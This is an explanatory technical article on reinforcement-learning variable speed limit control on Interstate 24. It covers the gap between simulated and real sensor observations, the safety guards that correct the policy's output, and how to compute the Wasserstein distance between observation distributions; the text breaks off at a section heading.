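# Simulated and real observations in reinforcement-learning control of roads and signals, and how to compare them with the Wasserstein distance

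## Learned traffic controllers and the gap between simulator and road

A learned traffic controller is a program that sets speed limits, signal timings or similar settings using a rule learned through reinforcement learning. During training, a program tries actions, receives a score for each, and gradually shifts towards those that score well. Nearly all of this training happens in a traffic simulator, but the finished rule runs on a real road, where sensor readings follow a different pattern from the simulated ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, connected such a controller to the overhead speed-limit signs of Interstate 24 near Nashville and measured how far the real readings were from the simulated ones. It is harder to tell from such a measurement how the controller works on the road,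 partly because several distinct ideas have similar names.

### Signals, ramp meters and variable speed limits

A traffic signal divides the green time at a junction among conflicting streams of vehicles. In *The Real Deal*, a review of learned signal control, Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) distinguish fixed-time plans, which engineers work out from past traffic data, from actuated control, which adds detectors and fixed rules, such as holding the green while cars keep arriving. Adaptive control predicts traffic and optimises the timings as conditions change. Reinforcement learning is one way to build an adaptive controller. Reported gains need careful interpretation because researchers often compare learned signals with fixed-time plans, whereas actuated control is the prevailing practice, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026)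 points out.

A ramp meter is a signal on a freeway entrance. According to the Federal Highway Administration, it controls the rate at which vehicles join the freeway, usually by releasing them one or two at a time. The rate often depends on the volume and speed of the traffic already on the freeway.

Variable speed limits act on the main road. Overhead signs show a lower limit when traffic ahead slows, so that drivers reach the end of a queue slowly enough to stop. The US Department of Transportation's *Active Traffic Management* (2026) reports estimated crash reductions of 34% for a freeway installation in Wyoming and 29% for one in Georgia. Most systems follow simple rules. A typical system shows the slowest speed measured nearby, rounded to a multiple of ten, and raises the limit in steps of 10 mph on the signs further back.

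In 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no deployment of learned signal control, and *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) still described it as largely undeployed in urban networks. The I-24 speed-limit system is therefore unusual in having a field record.

### A gantry as a learning agent

*MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) presents the training scheme behind the I-24 controller. Each gantry is a reinforcement-learning agent, or decision-maker. At each decision it receives an observation of five numbers: the traffic speed and occupancy at its own sensor, the same two readings at the next gantry upstream, and the speed limit that the next gantry downstream has just chosen. Occupancy is the share of time that vehicles cover a sensor's detection zone, and it rises as traffic thickens.

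The state is everything that affects what traffic will do next, including the position and speed of every vehicle and the intentions of every driver. The gantry receives only a small part of it. The literature uses the term loosely. *MARVEL* calls the five numbers the state, while a follow-up paper, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), more precisely calls them the observation.

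The action is the limit to post: 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The policy is the learned rule that turns an observation into an action, in this case a small neural network that all the gantries share. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number that combines three aims:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{adaptability}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{safety}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{mobility}}$$

The adaptability term is −10 if traffic moves at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30 mph, and zero otherwise. The safety term penalises a sign that shows over 10 mph more than the next sign downstream, and rewards an orderly step-down in the speeds shown. The mobility term runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the measured traffic speed, up to 70 mph.

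Suppose traffic passes a gantry at 32 mph, the next sign downstream shows 30, and the gantry posts 60. The adaptability term is −10, the safety term is −6 and the mobility term is about 0.34, which gives a reward of roughly −3.6. If the gantry had posted 30, both penalties would have been zero and the reward would have been about +0.17. Over many such trials, the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that it is more likely to post 30 when traffic is slow.

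A good action now can still lead to trouble later, so the algorithm maximises a sum over the whole episode (one run of the training scenario), in which later rewards count for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy and γ is the discount factor, which is 0.99 in *MARVEL*. With one decision a minute, a reward an hour ahead has a weight of about 0.55.

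The transition dynamics are the probabilities of the next traffic state given the present state and the action, and they connect one decision to the next. On a freeway, these probabilities depend on how many drivers obey the sign, how hard they brake, and how many join at the next ramp. Nobody can write them out as a formula, but the algorithms in common use need only a very large number of examples, each showing a state, an action and the state that followed.

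### Why training happens in a simulator

Collecting those examples on the road is possible in principle but dangerous, because an untrained network posts speed limits more or less at random and will at some point show 70 mph above a standing queue. Chen and colleagues note that a controller's mistakes may be fatal when its decisions affect many road users.

Live training would also be slow. In *MARVEL*, the rewards climbed over roughly the first 10,000 time steps and then fluctuated. If each step is one minute and each episode is a two-hour cycle in which congestion builds and clears, those steps amount to about 83 cycles. On a road with one morning peak per working day, that would take about four months, and the designers would have to start again whenever they changed the reward. In simulation, a complete training run took 12.5 hours on their desktop computer. A simulator can also replay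 the same morning under two different controllers, which is impossible on a real road.

A traffic microsimulator moves each vehicle separately in small time steps. At each step, a car-following model computes how much a vehicle accelerates or brakes, given its own speed and the speeds of vehicles around it, and other rules govern lane changes. Virtual detectors on the simulated road measure speed and occupancy much as roadside sensors would. Coarser simulators treat traffic as a flow with a volume, a speed and a density. Even among simulators that track single vehicles, the more detailed ones run more slowly. CityFlow, which its developers built for reinforcement learning, runs about 20 times as fast as the widely used open-source simulator SUMO because it simplifies so much, according to Chen and colleagues. The I-24 team used TransModeler, a commercial microsimulator in which the modeller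 sets the share of drivers who obey the signs.

### Observation distributions

A gantry receives hundreds of observations over a morning. Their distribution records how often each possible observation occurs. The table gives an invented example for one component of the observation, the speed at one sensor.

| Speed at the sensor | Share of simulated readings | Share of real readings |
|---|---|---|
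| 35 mph or less | 30% | 20% |
| Above 35, up to 55 mph | 10% | 30% |
| Above 55 mph | 60% | 50% |

Simulated traffic in this example is mostly either jammed or free, while real traffic spends much more time in between. Such a difference between the simulated and real observation distributions is a domain mismatch. Zhang and colleagues, in the field-deployment paper, describe it as the case in which real observations "may not overlap with the ones in simulation", but that is only the extreme case. In the table, every speed band occurs in both simulated and real traffic, so the policy was trained on all of them, but in different proportions. If a real reading fell outside the range of the simulated ones, the network would have to extrapolate, which is probably worse.

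A single column of speeds also doesn't show how the five numbers vary together. Slow traffic normally comes with high occupancy. If a faulty sensor paired low speeds with low occupancy, the separate tables for speed and occupancy could look ordinary even though the policy had never received those combinations. A comparison of observation distributions therefore has to treat the five numbers jointly.

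Any such distribution is defined for a stated period, place and policy. The policy matters because the limits it posts change how people drive, and therefore the next readings. Two controllers with different policies would get different observations on the same road on identical mornings.

### Reality gap and performance gap

Robotics has dealt with the same problem for longer, and its vocabulary is tidier. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the difference between two environments from the difference between two performances. The reality gap concerns the environments, and consists mainly of a part for dynamics and a part for perception:

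$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\left[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{real}}\left[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

T is the transition dynamics, O is the sensor model that turns a state s into an observation, and D is some measure of dissimilarity. The gap is how differently the simulator would have continued from the traffic states and actions that occur on the real road, and how differently its sensors would have reported those states.

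Domain mismatch is different because it pools all the observations collected, whatever the traffic conditions. A simulator that modelled drivers and sensors perfectly would still produce a mismatch if the modeller gave it heavier traffic than the road carries.

The performance gap belongs to one policy. It is the difference between the total reward J that the policy earns in the simulator and on the road:

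$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

Either the observation gap or the performance gap can be large while the other is small. Suppose a policy posts 30 mph when the sensor reads 35 mph or less, and 70 mph otherwise. If free-flowing traffic travels at 71 mph in the simulator and 80 mph on the road, every free-flow observation is off by 9 mph. The rewards are still identical, because the policy posts 70 mph in both places and the mobility term counts no speed above 70 mph. Now suppose simulated and real traffic match perfectly, but the roadside sensor reads 2 mph too high. When a queue moves at 34 mph, the policy receives a reading of 36 mph on the road and keeps the sign at 70 mph, whereas in the simulator it lowers the sign to 30 mph. Approaching drivers on the road get no warning, and each such decision, scored on the true speed, incurs the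 ten-point adaptability penalty. If the morning queue tends to settle near 34 mph, the performance gap is large.

The effect of a difference between simulated and real speeds depends on where it falls relative to the points at which the policy changes its action, and its size in miles per hour is a poor guide to that. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact replica of the real world is neither achievable nor necessary for successful transfer, and that in practice reducing the performance gap matters more than reducing the reality gap. They also warn that a policy may earn high rewards in training by exploiting simulator errors. For example, if simulated drivers braked the instant a sign changed, training could favour a policy that posts its warnings too late for real drivers.

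The performance gap can be close to zero even for a bad policy. A policy that posted 70 mph around the clock might do equally badly in the simulator and on the road. Taking the gap's absolute value also hides whether performance improved or worsened. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for learned traffic signals, keeps the sign by subtracting simulated from real average travel time, so a positive number means the policy did worse in the "real" environment. That environment is a second simulation, which lets the researchers introduce one fault at a time. Delays in carrying out signal changes produced the largest performance gaps of any fault they tried, although such delays don't affect the sensors. Among the faults that corrupt observations, failed detectors had the smallest median effect on travel time.

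A controller is robust if its performance stays acceptable when conditions change. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* lists fluctuating demand, incidents, sensor failures and environmental disruptions among the conditions, and safety, efficiency and stability among the qualities to preserve. A controller may well be robust for one combination of condition and quality but not for another, so calling it robust tells readers little unless both are specified. On I-24, Zhang and colleagues called their policy robust to the domain mismatch because the safety guards, fixed rules that correct the policy's output before the signs show it, left up to 98% of its decisions unchanged. The mismatch was a shift in observations, which they measured with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution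 into the other. They judged performance by how often the guards did not intervene, which is not a direct measure of travel time or crashes. What can we infer about a controller's performance on the road from the measured distance between its simulated and real observations?

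## How real observations come to differ from simulated ones

On I-24, radar units measure the speeds of cars. These speeds are averaged for each lane, then averaged again over lanes and time, and a rule picks one radar unit for each gantry. In the training simulator, a virtual detector took a single one-minute average. Part of the mismatch therefore comes from engineering choices and would remain even if the simulated drivers behaved exactly like the real ones.

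### The controller on I-24

The system covers 17 miles of interstate south of Nashville. It has 34 gantries over the westbound lanes, which lead into the city, and 33 over the eastbound lanes, spaced about half a mile apart, according to the 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues. All 67 run the same policy. Every 30 seconds, each gantry chooses a new speed limit and shows it across all lanes.

Number the gantries in one direction from the downstream end, so that gantry i+1 is the next one upstream of gantry i. The observation of gantry i at time t is then

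$$o_t^i = \left[\,v_t^i,\ \mathrm{occ}_t^i,\ v_t^{i+1},\ \mathrm{occ}_t^{i+1},\ a_t^{i-1}\,\right]$$

where v is the speed and occ the occupancy at a gantry's assigned sensor, and a is the limit that the next gantry downstream intends to post. The software rescales all five numbers to run from 0 to 1. The gantry furthest downstream has no neighbour ahead of it, so it receives the maximum limit, 70 mph, as its fifth number.

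Because of that fifth number, the gantries must choose in order. Gantry 1 chooses first, its choice becomes part of gantry 2's observation, and so on upstream. One round on the westbound side consists of 34 successive decisions.

### Training traffic and real traffic

The training scenario in *MARVEL*, by Zhang and colleagues, was a four-lane, seven-mile stretch of I-24 westbound with 15 gantries. Eight gantries upstream of an on-ramp were learning agents, and the other seven showed 70 mph throughout. In the first hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane per hour arrived on the main road, and the two-lane ramp added about 1,000 per lane. Excluding the stretch's two other ramps, total demand was 9,400 vehicles an hour, and a queue grew back from the merge. In the second hour, the main road's inflow halved, which reduced the total to 5,700, and the queue cleared.

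Each episode repeated that cycle, with some random variation in driver behaviour. The policy therefore learned from a single queue, always caused by the same merge.

Real morning traffic on I-24 is less regular than the simulated traffic. The road carries over 160,000 vehicles a day and has stop-and-go waves, bands of slow traffic that travel upstream through faster traffic. On Monday 22 April 2024, the first wave appeared at 5:30 am. The team traced a virtual vehicle through the recorded speeds, and its speed sometimes changed by more than 50 mph. By design, the simulator generated no such waves, and it generated no crashes either. Zhang and colleagues counted 546 episodes of non-recurrent congestion (slowdowns caused by crashes and other incidents) between 1 January and 20 June 2024, or about three a day over the two directions.

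Waves change which readings occur together, as well as the average speed. In a single long queue, when traffic is slow at one gantry, it is usually slow at the next gantry upstream too, except at the queue's tail. A series of waves has many tails, so a slow reading next to a fast one is probably far more common on the road than it was in training.

Drivers also differ between simulation and reality. In training, 5% of drivers obeyed the signs, because the team expected low compliance in the area. The rest of the drivers' behaviour came from the simulator's default car-following settings, which the team had not fitted to I-24. Nobody knows the true compliance rate. The effective rate may be well above 5%, because a driver who obeys also holds back the cars behind. Real traffic also involves a mix of vehicle types and unpredictable weather, as Zhang and colleagues note in the 2025 paper.

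Some of the mismatch arises because the same kinds of observation occur in different proportions, which has nothing to do with how realistic the simulator is. The furthest downstream of the eight training agents always received 70 as its fifth number, and an eighth of all training observations came from this agent. On the real road, the same is true of only two of the 67 gantries, or 3%. The real system also runs day and night, so observations pooled over whole days contain far more free-flowing traffic than a two-hour episode built around a queue.

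| | Training in the simulator | I-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 7 miles, one direction, 8 learning agents | 17 miles, two directions, 67 agents |
| Congestion | One queue at one merge | Several bottlenecks, stop-and-go waves, incidents |
| Drivers who obey the signs | 5% | Unknown |
| Sensors | One at each gantry | Radar about every 0.3 miles, one unit chosen per gantry |
| Averaging | 60 seconds | 30-second reports, averaged over 90 seconds |
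| Highest limit | 70 mph everywhere | 55 or 65 mph at some gantries |
| Corrections to the policy's output | None | Action mask and three safety guards |

### From passing vehicles to five numbers

Sixty radar units along the corridor, most of them on the shoulder, measure every lane in both directions. They can record individual vehicles, but the state has set them to report each lane's average speed every 30 seconds so that their data match those from older sensors elsewhere in Tennessee. The software then averages these reports over 90 seconds to reduce noise, giving more weight to reports that cover more vehicles.

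Suppose a wave arrives and traffic at one sensor drops at once from 65 to 20 mph. If the volume stays constant and the wave arrives just as a reporting interval begins, the next three readings are

$$\frac{65+65+20}{3}=50,\qquad \frac{65+20+20}{3}=35,\qquad \frac{20+20+20}{3}=20.$$

Two of the three show speeds at which no car was travelling. If the wave arrives in the middle of an interval, all three do. A 60-second average taken once a minute, as in training, produces at most one such reading. If a slow patch lasts only 30 seconds, the readings from the real road never fall below 50 mph. Longer averaging adds readings in the middle of the speed range and removes some at the bottom. This also affects the policy, whose warnings became more accurate when the I-24 team gave it finer speeds from roadside cameras.

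There are more radar units than gantries, so the software chooses one unit for each gantry from those between it and the next gantry downstream. Zhang and colleagues write in *MARVEL* that the software chooses the unit with the lowest speed if occupancy is high at all of those units or low at all of them. Otherwise it chooses the one with the highest occupancy.

This is a sensible way to find traffic problems, but it shifts the distribution towards slow and crowded readings. If two sensors each read 35 mph or less 20% of the time, independently of each other, the slower reading would be 35 mph or less 36% of the time. Neighbouring sensors on a real road mostly slow down together, so the true shift is smaller. The selected sensor can also change between two decisions, which makes the observation jump even though the traffic at each sensor has hardly changed.

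Radar reports sometimes go missing, and the software fills the gaps by interpolation. Interpolating between a queue at 20 mph and free traffic at 68 mph could give 44 mph, which again may be a speed nobody drove. Finally, a simulator provides exact readings instantly, whereas real readings contain errors and must pass from the roadside through the state's traffic management software to reach the controller.

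The team could have removed much of this difference by reproducing the 30-second reports, the 90-second window, the several detectors per gantry and the selection rule in the simulator. Driver behaviour and weather are much harder to reproduce. A measured distance between simulated and real observations doesn't separate differences caused by data preparation from those caused by drivers and weather.

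### The action mask and the safety guards

The policy's network takes an observation and gives each of the five limits a probability. This output then goes through several fixed rules before it reaches the sign, because the operators have to meet requirements that a reward can encourage but not guarantee.

The action mask enforces a rule in the US manual on traffic signs, which allows a drop of at most 10 mph from one sign to the next where traffic slows down. It deletes every limit above

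$$a_t^{i-1} + 10$$

and leaves the policy to choose among the rest. If the next gantry downstream intends to post 40, the policy can choose 30, 40 or 50. The rule puts no limit on increases in the direction of travel. Zhang and colleagues switched the mask on for testing but not for training. In their later work they count it as part of the policy, so the published override rate leaves out any decision that only the mask changed.

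The speed-matching guard answers a requirement of the traffic management centre, which wants limits that drivers can make sense of. It acts on the two extremes, where the policy is most likely to be far from the actual speed. Let f(v) be the next multiple of ten above the measured speed v. The guard outputs

$$V = \begin{cases} \min\left(a_t^{i-1}+10,\ f(v_t^i)\right) & \text{if the policy chose 30} \\ f(v_t^i) & \text{if it chose 70 and occupancy is high} \\ a_t^i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

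and keeps the result between 30 and 70. If the policy chose 30 while traffic moves at 57 mph and the next gantry downstream intends 40, the guard raises the limit to 50. If the policy chose 70 in dense traffic moving at 44 mph, the guard lowers it to 50.

Taken literally, this formula conflicts with the training reward, which penalises every choice except 30 at speeds of 35 mph or less. Between 30 and 35 mph, the guard overrides the 30 that the policy learned to post. At 33 mph, for example, f(v) is 40, so the guard changes the 30 to 40.

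The maximum-limit guard lowers any value that exceeds the legal limit at a gantry. In training the maximum was 70 mph everywhere, but on the road it is 65 or 55 at a few gantries, including the six westbound ones nearest to downtown Nashville and six eastbound ones. At these gantries the guard lowers the value whenever the policy chooses 70, which is most of the time in light traffic. Operators can also set lower maximums for roadworks.

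When a sign shows a higher limit than the signs on either side of it, the debounce guard lowers it to the higher of those two limits. Without it, a driver who passed signs showing 30, 60 and 50 would speed up and then slow down again. The guard changes the sequence to 30, 50, 50.

These rules run in a fixed order. The mask and the speed-matching guard act at each gantry in turn, and the corrected value goes upstream as the next gantry's fifth number. The software applies the legal maximums only after the whole chain has finished, and then applies the debounce rule. A gantry with a maximum of 55 can therefore show 55 to drivers while the next gantry upstream receives 70. This order keeps 55 and 65, which never occurred in training, out of the observations.

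### How the controller's output returns as input

A changed speed limit affects observations most quickly through the chain of gantries, within one round of decisions and before any driver has reacted. Suppose traffic at gantry 1 moves at 33 mph, the policy chooses a limit of 30, and the speed-matching guard raises it to 40. Gantry 2 then receives 40 instead of 30, and the mask allows a limit of up to 50 there instead of 40. If the policy sets the highest allowed limit at each gantry upstream, the signs return to 70 by gantry 4 rather than gantry 5, and the slow-down zone is half a mile shorter.

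In training, each gantry's choice reached the next gantry's observation unaltered. On the road, the mask and a guard may have altered that choice before it becomes the fifth number in the observation, so the number's distribution can shift with no change in traffic. An analysis in *MARVEL* suggests that such a shift would matter most in the zones where traffic slows towards a queue, because the policy relied more heavily on the neighbour's choice there. However, the analysis used only five samples for each of six situations.

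Drivers' responses to the signs also make real observations differ from simulated ones, but more slowly. *MARVEL* demonstrates the effect of these responses in simulated tests with a single bottleneck on the 17-mile corridor. With all signs fixed at 70 mph, the longest queue was about the same whether half of the drivers or all of them obeyed the signs. Under the learned policy with its mask, the longest queue was about 2.4 times as long as with fixed signs when half of the drivers obeyed, and about four times as long when all did. Under an older rule that matches limits to measured speeds, it was nearly six times as long when half obeyed and more than seven times as long when all did.

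*MARVEL* defines a queue as traffic slower than 35 mph, which probably explains much of the increase. When every driver obeys a 30 mph limit, the sensors read about 30 mph, and the policy learned to post 30 mph at that reading. The controller can therefore cause some of the congestion readings it responds to. This feedback is weak when few drivers comply, so how much the policy affects its own observations on I-24 depends on the compliance rate there, which is unknown.

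The whole cycle fits on one line. Let s be the state of the traffic, o the observations of all gantries, and u the limits that the signs show:

$$o_t \sim O(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad u_t = g\big(\pi, o_t\big), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, u_t)$$

O, π and T are the sensor model, the policy and the transition dynamics, as before, except that O now includes the averaging and selection. The function g applies the policy along the chain together with its mask and guards. The observation distribution over N decisions is the average of the distributions at each of them:

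$$P(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \Pr(o_t = o)$$

Changing O, π, g, T or the pattern of demand generally changes P. The observation distribution therefore depends on the road, the sensors and the policy.

For example, when the system launched, the learned policy ran in open loop from 1 January to 8 March 2024. It received live data and computed limits, but the signs did not show them. If the older rule-based controller still set the signs then, as it probably did, the four traffic readings in each observation reflected that controller's limits, while the fifth number came from the learned policy. From 8 March the learned policy ran in closed loop and affected all five numbers. Observations from February and April could therefore differ even if demand, weather and drivers had stayed the same. For the same reason, a team that retrains its policy to fit the real observations will get somewhat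 different observations once the new policy controls the signs.

### Sources particular to traffic signals

Learned signal controllers at junctions have most of these problems and several of their own. Chen and colleagues described the hardware problems in a 2022 review, parts of which are now out of date. At that time many agencies relied on loop detectors, which are wires buried in the road surface. These are cheap, accurate and unaffected by weather, but they wear out. Agencies increasingly replaced failed loops with radar or video, which are less accurate in bad weather, and video also does poorly at night. The mismatch between simulated and real observations at a junction could therefore vary with the time of day and the weather, and change again after a repair. Researchers paid little attention to this. In a survey that the review cites, 67% of papers on learned signal control named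 no source for the data their controllers would need.

Detectors at junctions also cover only a short stretch of road, and agencies choose different lengths. *Sim2Signal*, the 2026 benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues, tests zones that reach between 10 and 100 metres back from the stop line. If a waiting car takes up about 7 metres, a 20-metre zone holds three cars per lane, and a queue of four produces the same count as a queue of twenty. A policy that learned in simulation to give long queues more green cannot distinguish them. The benchmark also makes each lane's detector fail with a probability of 5% to 70%, and a failed detector stays out of service for the whole episode. If it reports zero vehicles, a full lane looks the same as an empty one.

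Many learned controllers also exchange readings or decisions with neighbouring junctions, much as the gantries do. Agencies reported weak connections that lost or delayed such messages, according to the 2022 review.

Other faults affect the policy's actions. A simulated signal can change as soon as the policy selects a change, whereas a real one may have to finish a countdown first. Al Rafi and colleagues let their agents decide every 10 seconds and delay the resulting change by 20 to 60 seconds. With the longest delay, an agent makes five more decisions before its first one takes effect, all based on observations that do not yet reflect the first.

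Real signal programs also forbid many changes. They enforce minimum green times, clearance intervals that let the junction empty, and often a fixed sequence of phases (sets of movements that have green together). In several of the benchmark's settings, rules modelled on US signal controllers block about 43% of the possible changes. When the agent selects a blocked change, the controller ignores it and holds the current phase. The queue that the change would have served keeps growing. Even if the sensors work perfectly, the next observations then contain longer queues than the policy's choices would have produced in training.

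An approaching fire engine or train has a similar but larger effect, because the signal switches to a fixed routine that clears the vehicle's path. Chen and colleagues report that controllers typically need several signal cycles to recover, during which the policy has to deal with the queues the routine left behind.

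## The Wasserstein distance between two sets of observations

In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with the least carrying. The Wasserstein distance applies his question to probability. If one distribution is the pile and the other is the ditch, the distance between them is the average distance the sand moves under the plan that makes this average smallest. Computer scientists often call it the earth mover's distance. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018) lists its various names in a footnote.

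### Moving probability at the least cost

In the invented table of speeds from the first section, the slow, middle and fast bands held 30%, 10% and 60% of the simulated readings, and 20%, 30% and 50% of the real ones. Let 25, 45 and 65 mph stand for the three bands. To turn the simulated distribution into the real one, the cheapest plan moves 10% of the readings up from 25 to 45 mph and another 10% down from 65 to 45 mph:

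$$0.10 \times 20 + 0.10 \times 20 = 4 \text{ mph}$$

The average speed is 51 mph in both distributions, so a comparison of averages would have shown no mismatch at all.

In general, let the simulated distribution put a share $a_i$ on observation $x_i$, and the real one a share $b_j$ on observation $y_j$. A transport plan is a table of numbers $P_{ij}$, each of which is the share that moves from $x_i$ to $y_j$. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

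$$W_1 = \min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, d(x_i, y_j) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = a_i, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j$$

The two conditions require everything to leave the simulated side and the right amount to arrive at each place on the real side. The ground distance d is the chosen distance between two single observations.

Monge required all the sand from one spot to go to one destination, which can make the task impossible. For example, if every simulated reading is 50 mph, while half of the real ones are 40 and half are 60, the pile at 50 has to be split. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich allowed splitting in 1942, and the formula above is his version.

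W1 is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is the same in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from a simulated run to Tuesday's traffic can't exceed the distance from the run to Monday's traffic plus the distance from Monday's to Tuesday's. The subscript is the power to which the ground distance is raised. W2 uses squared distances and takes the square root of the total, so a few long moves affect it more than they affect W1.

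### Two samples of equal size

In practice, engineers have samples of observations and not complete distributions. If both samples contain n observations, each observation has a share of 1/n, and there is always a cheapest plan that splits nothing, as Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, prove. The problem is then to pair each simulated observation with one real observation:

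$$W_1 = \min_{\sigma} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(x_i, y_{\sigma(i)}\big)$$

Here σ is a pairing, and the minimum is over all n! pairings. Trying them all is infeasible, since there are already more than $10^{100}$ when n = 70.

When each observation is a single number, sorting solves the problem. Suppose a simulated sensor gives speeds of 30, 50, 68 and 70 mph and a real one gives 20, 45, 60 and 71 mph. Pair the slowest with the slowest, the second slowest with the second slowest, and so on:

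$$W_1 = \frac{|30-20| + |50-45| + |68-60| + |70-71|}{4} = \frac{10+5+8+1}{4} = 6 \text{ mph}$$

Sorting works because crossing two pairs never reduces the total distance moved. If 30 went to 45 and 50 went to 20, those two moves would total 15 + 30 = 45 mph instead of 10 + 5 = 15. Any other pairing can be turned into the sorted one by uncrossing pairs, without ever increasing the total. W1 is slightly larger than the 5.5 mph difference between the average speeds because the fastest pair differs in the opposite direction from the other three. This offsets part of their difference in the averages but not in W1.

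For samples of different sizes, there is an equivalent formula based on the cumulative distribution F(v), the share of readings at or below speed v:

$$W_1 = \int \left| F_{\text{sim}}(v) - F_{\text{real}}(v) \right| dv$$

This is the area between the two cumulative curves, and for the eight speeds above it is again 6 mph.

### One scale for speed, occupancy and speed limits

An observation on I-24 contains two speeds, two occupancies and a speed limit, so the ground distance has to combine different units. Suppose two observations differ by 6 mph in speed and 10 percentage points in occupancy. If the software stores occupancy as a fraction, the raw differences are 6 and 0.10, and speed accounts for nearly all of the distance. If it stores occupancy as a percentage, the raw differences for the same traffic are 6 and 10, and occupancy accounts for more of the distance than speed does.

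The usual remedy is min-max scaling, which maps each component to the interval from 0 to 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

If speeds are scaled by a range of 80 mph, the 6 mph difference becomes 0.075, which is less than the occupancy shift of 0.10. But which of the two is larger depends on the chosen range. The eight speeds in the example span 20 to 71 mph, and scaling by that range makes the same difference 0.118, which is more than 0.10. One faulty reading of 120 mph could widen the range so much that speed would have little effect on the distance. A published distance is therefore difficult to interpret without the ranges used for scaling.

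Both data sets must also be scaled with the same minimum and maximum. If engineers scaled each by its own, a sensor that always read 5 mph too high would produce a distance of zero, because the scaling would remove the error. Dao and Fern (2026) used a shared scale in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, which compares a four-legged robot with its simulator. They took the scale from the hardware data and applied it to every simulated sample. They scaled to the interval from −1 to 1, which makes every distance twice as large as it would be on the interval from 0 to 1.

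The fifth number in a gantry's observation, the limit chosen by the next gantry downstream, causes a further difficulty because it has only five possible values. In the field-deployment paper, Zhang and colleagues don't give the ranges they used to rescale the five components. If the limits run from 30 to 70 mph and the speeds from 0 to 80, the same 10 mph has two different weights:

| Difference between two observations | After scaling |
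|---|---|
| 10 mph in traffic speed (range 0 to 80) | 0.125 |
| 10 points in occupancy (range 0 to 100%) | 0.10 |
| One step in the neighbour's limit (range 30 to 70) | 0.25 |
| From 30 to 70 in the neighbour's limit | 1 |

One step on a sign thus counts as much as 20 mph of traffic speed. Most occupancy readings, by contrast, are near the bottom of the occupancy range. With 1,850 vehicles per lane per hour travelling at 65 mph, and about 7 metres for a car plus the detection zone, occupancy is only about 12%. Min-max scaling with these ranges would therefore give the neighbour's limit a lot of influence and occupancy little. Much of the distance could then come from the limits set by the policy and its guards rather than from the traffic.

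Engineers could instead treat the limits as unordered categories, with a distance of 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Then 30 would be as far from 40 as from 70, which seems worse for a quantity with a natural order. They also have to decide how to combine the differences across components. If two observations differ only by 0.075 in one speed and 0.10 in one occupancy, their Euclidean (straight-line) distance is 0.125, while the sum of the absolute differences is 0.175.

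None of these choices accounts for the policy. In the first section, a 2 mph sensor error moved the reading across the policy's threshold, so a sign above a queue stayed at 70 mph. On an 80 mph range, that error counts as only 0.025. Weighting each component by how strongly the policy responds to it would help a little, but the weights would change with every new policy, and a fixed weight would count a 2 mph error the same whether or not it crossed the threshold.

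### Computing the distance for whole observations

Observations with five components have no natural order, so sorting no longer works. The optimal plan is the solution of a linear programme, a problem in which the quantity to be minimised and the conditions are all sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. With 1,000 simulated and 1,000 real observations, there are a million unknowns $P_{ij}$ and 2,000 conditions.

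Python Optimal Transport (POT), which Zhang and colleagues cite for their distance, is a software library for such problems. The user first computes the table of all ground distances. The exact solver then uses the network simplex method, according to POT's *User guide*. This method starts from a valid plan and reroutes probability to lower the cost until no rerouting can lower it further. The library can return both the plan and its cost. The plan helps with diagnosis because it shows which simulated observations had to move furthest and in which components.

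The library's default ground distance is the squared Euclidean distance, and users who want W1 have to ask for the unsquared one. For the four pairs of speeds above, the default gives

$$\frac{10^2 + 5^2 + 8^2 + 1^2}{4} = 47.5$$

in squared miles per hour, and its square root, 6.9 mph, is W2. The field-deployment paper doesn't state which ground distance its designers used, so a reader can't tell whether its values are W1, W2 or the square of W2.

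Computing W1 exactly takes memory that grows with the square of the number of observations and time that grows roughly with the cube. Each gantry on I-24 receives one observation for each of its 2,880 daily decisions, so the 34 westbound gantries together receive 97,920 observations a day. A table of distances between one simulated day and one real day would have about 9.6 billion entries and take up about 77 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. The solver would need almost a million times as long as for 1,000 observations. Teams therefore either draw a smaller sample, which introduces sampling error, or use a substitute for W1 that takes less computation.

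### Cheaper substitutes

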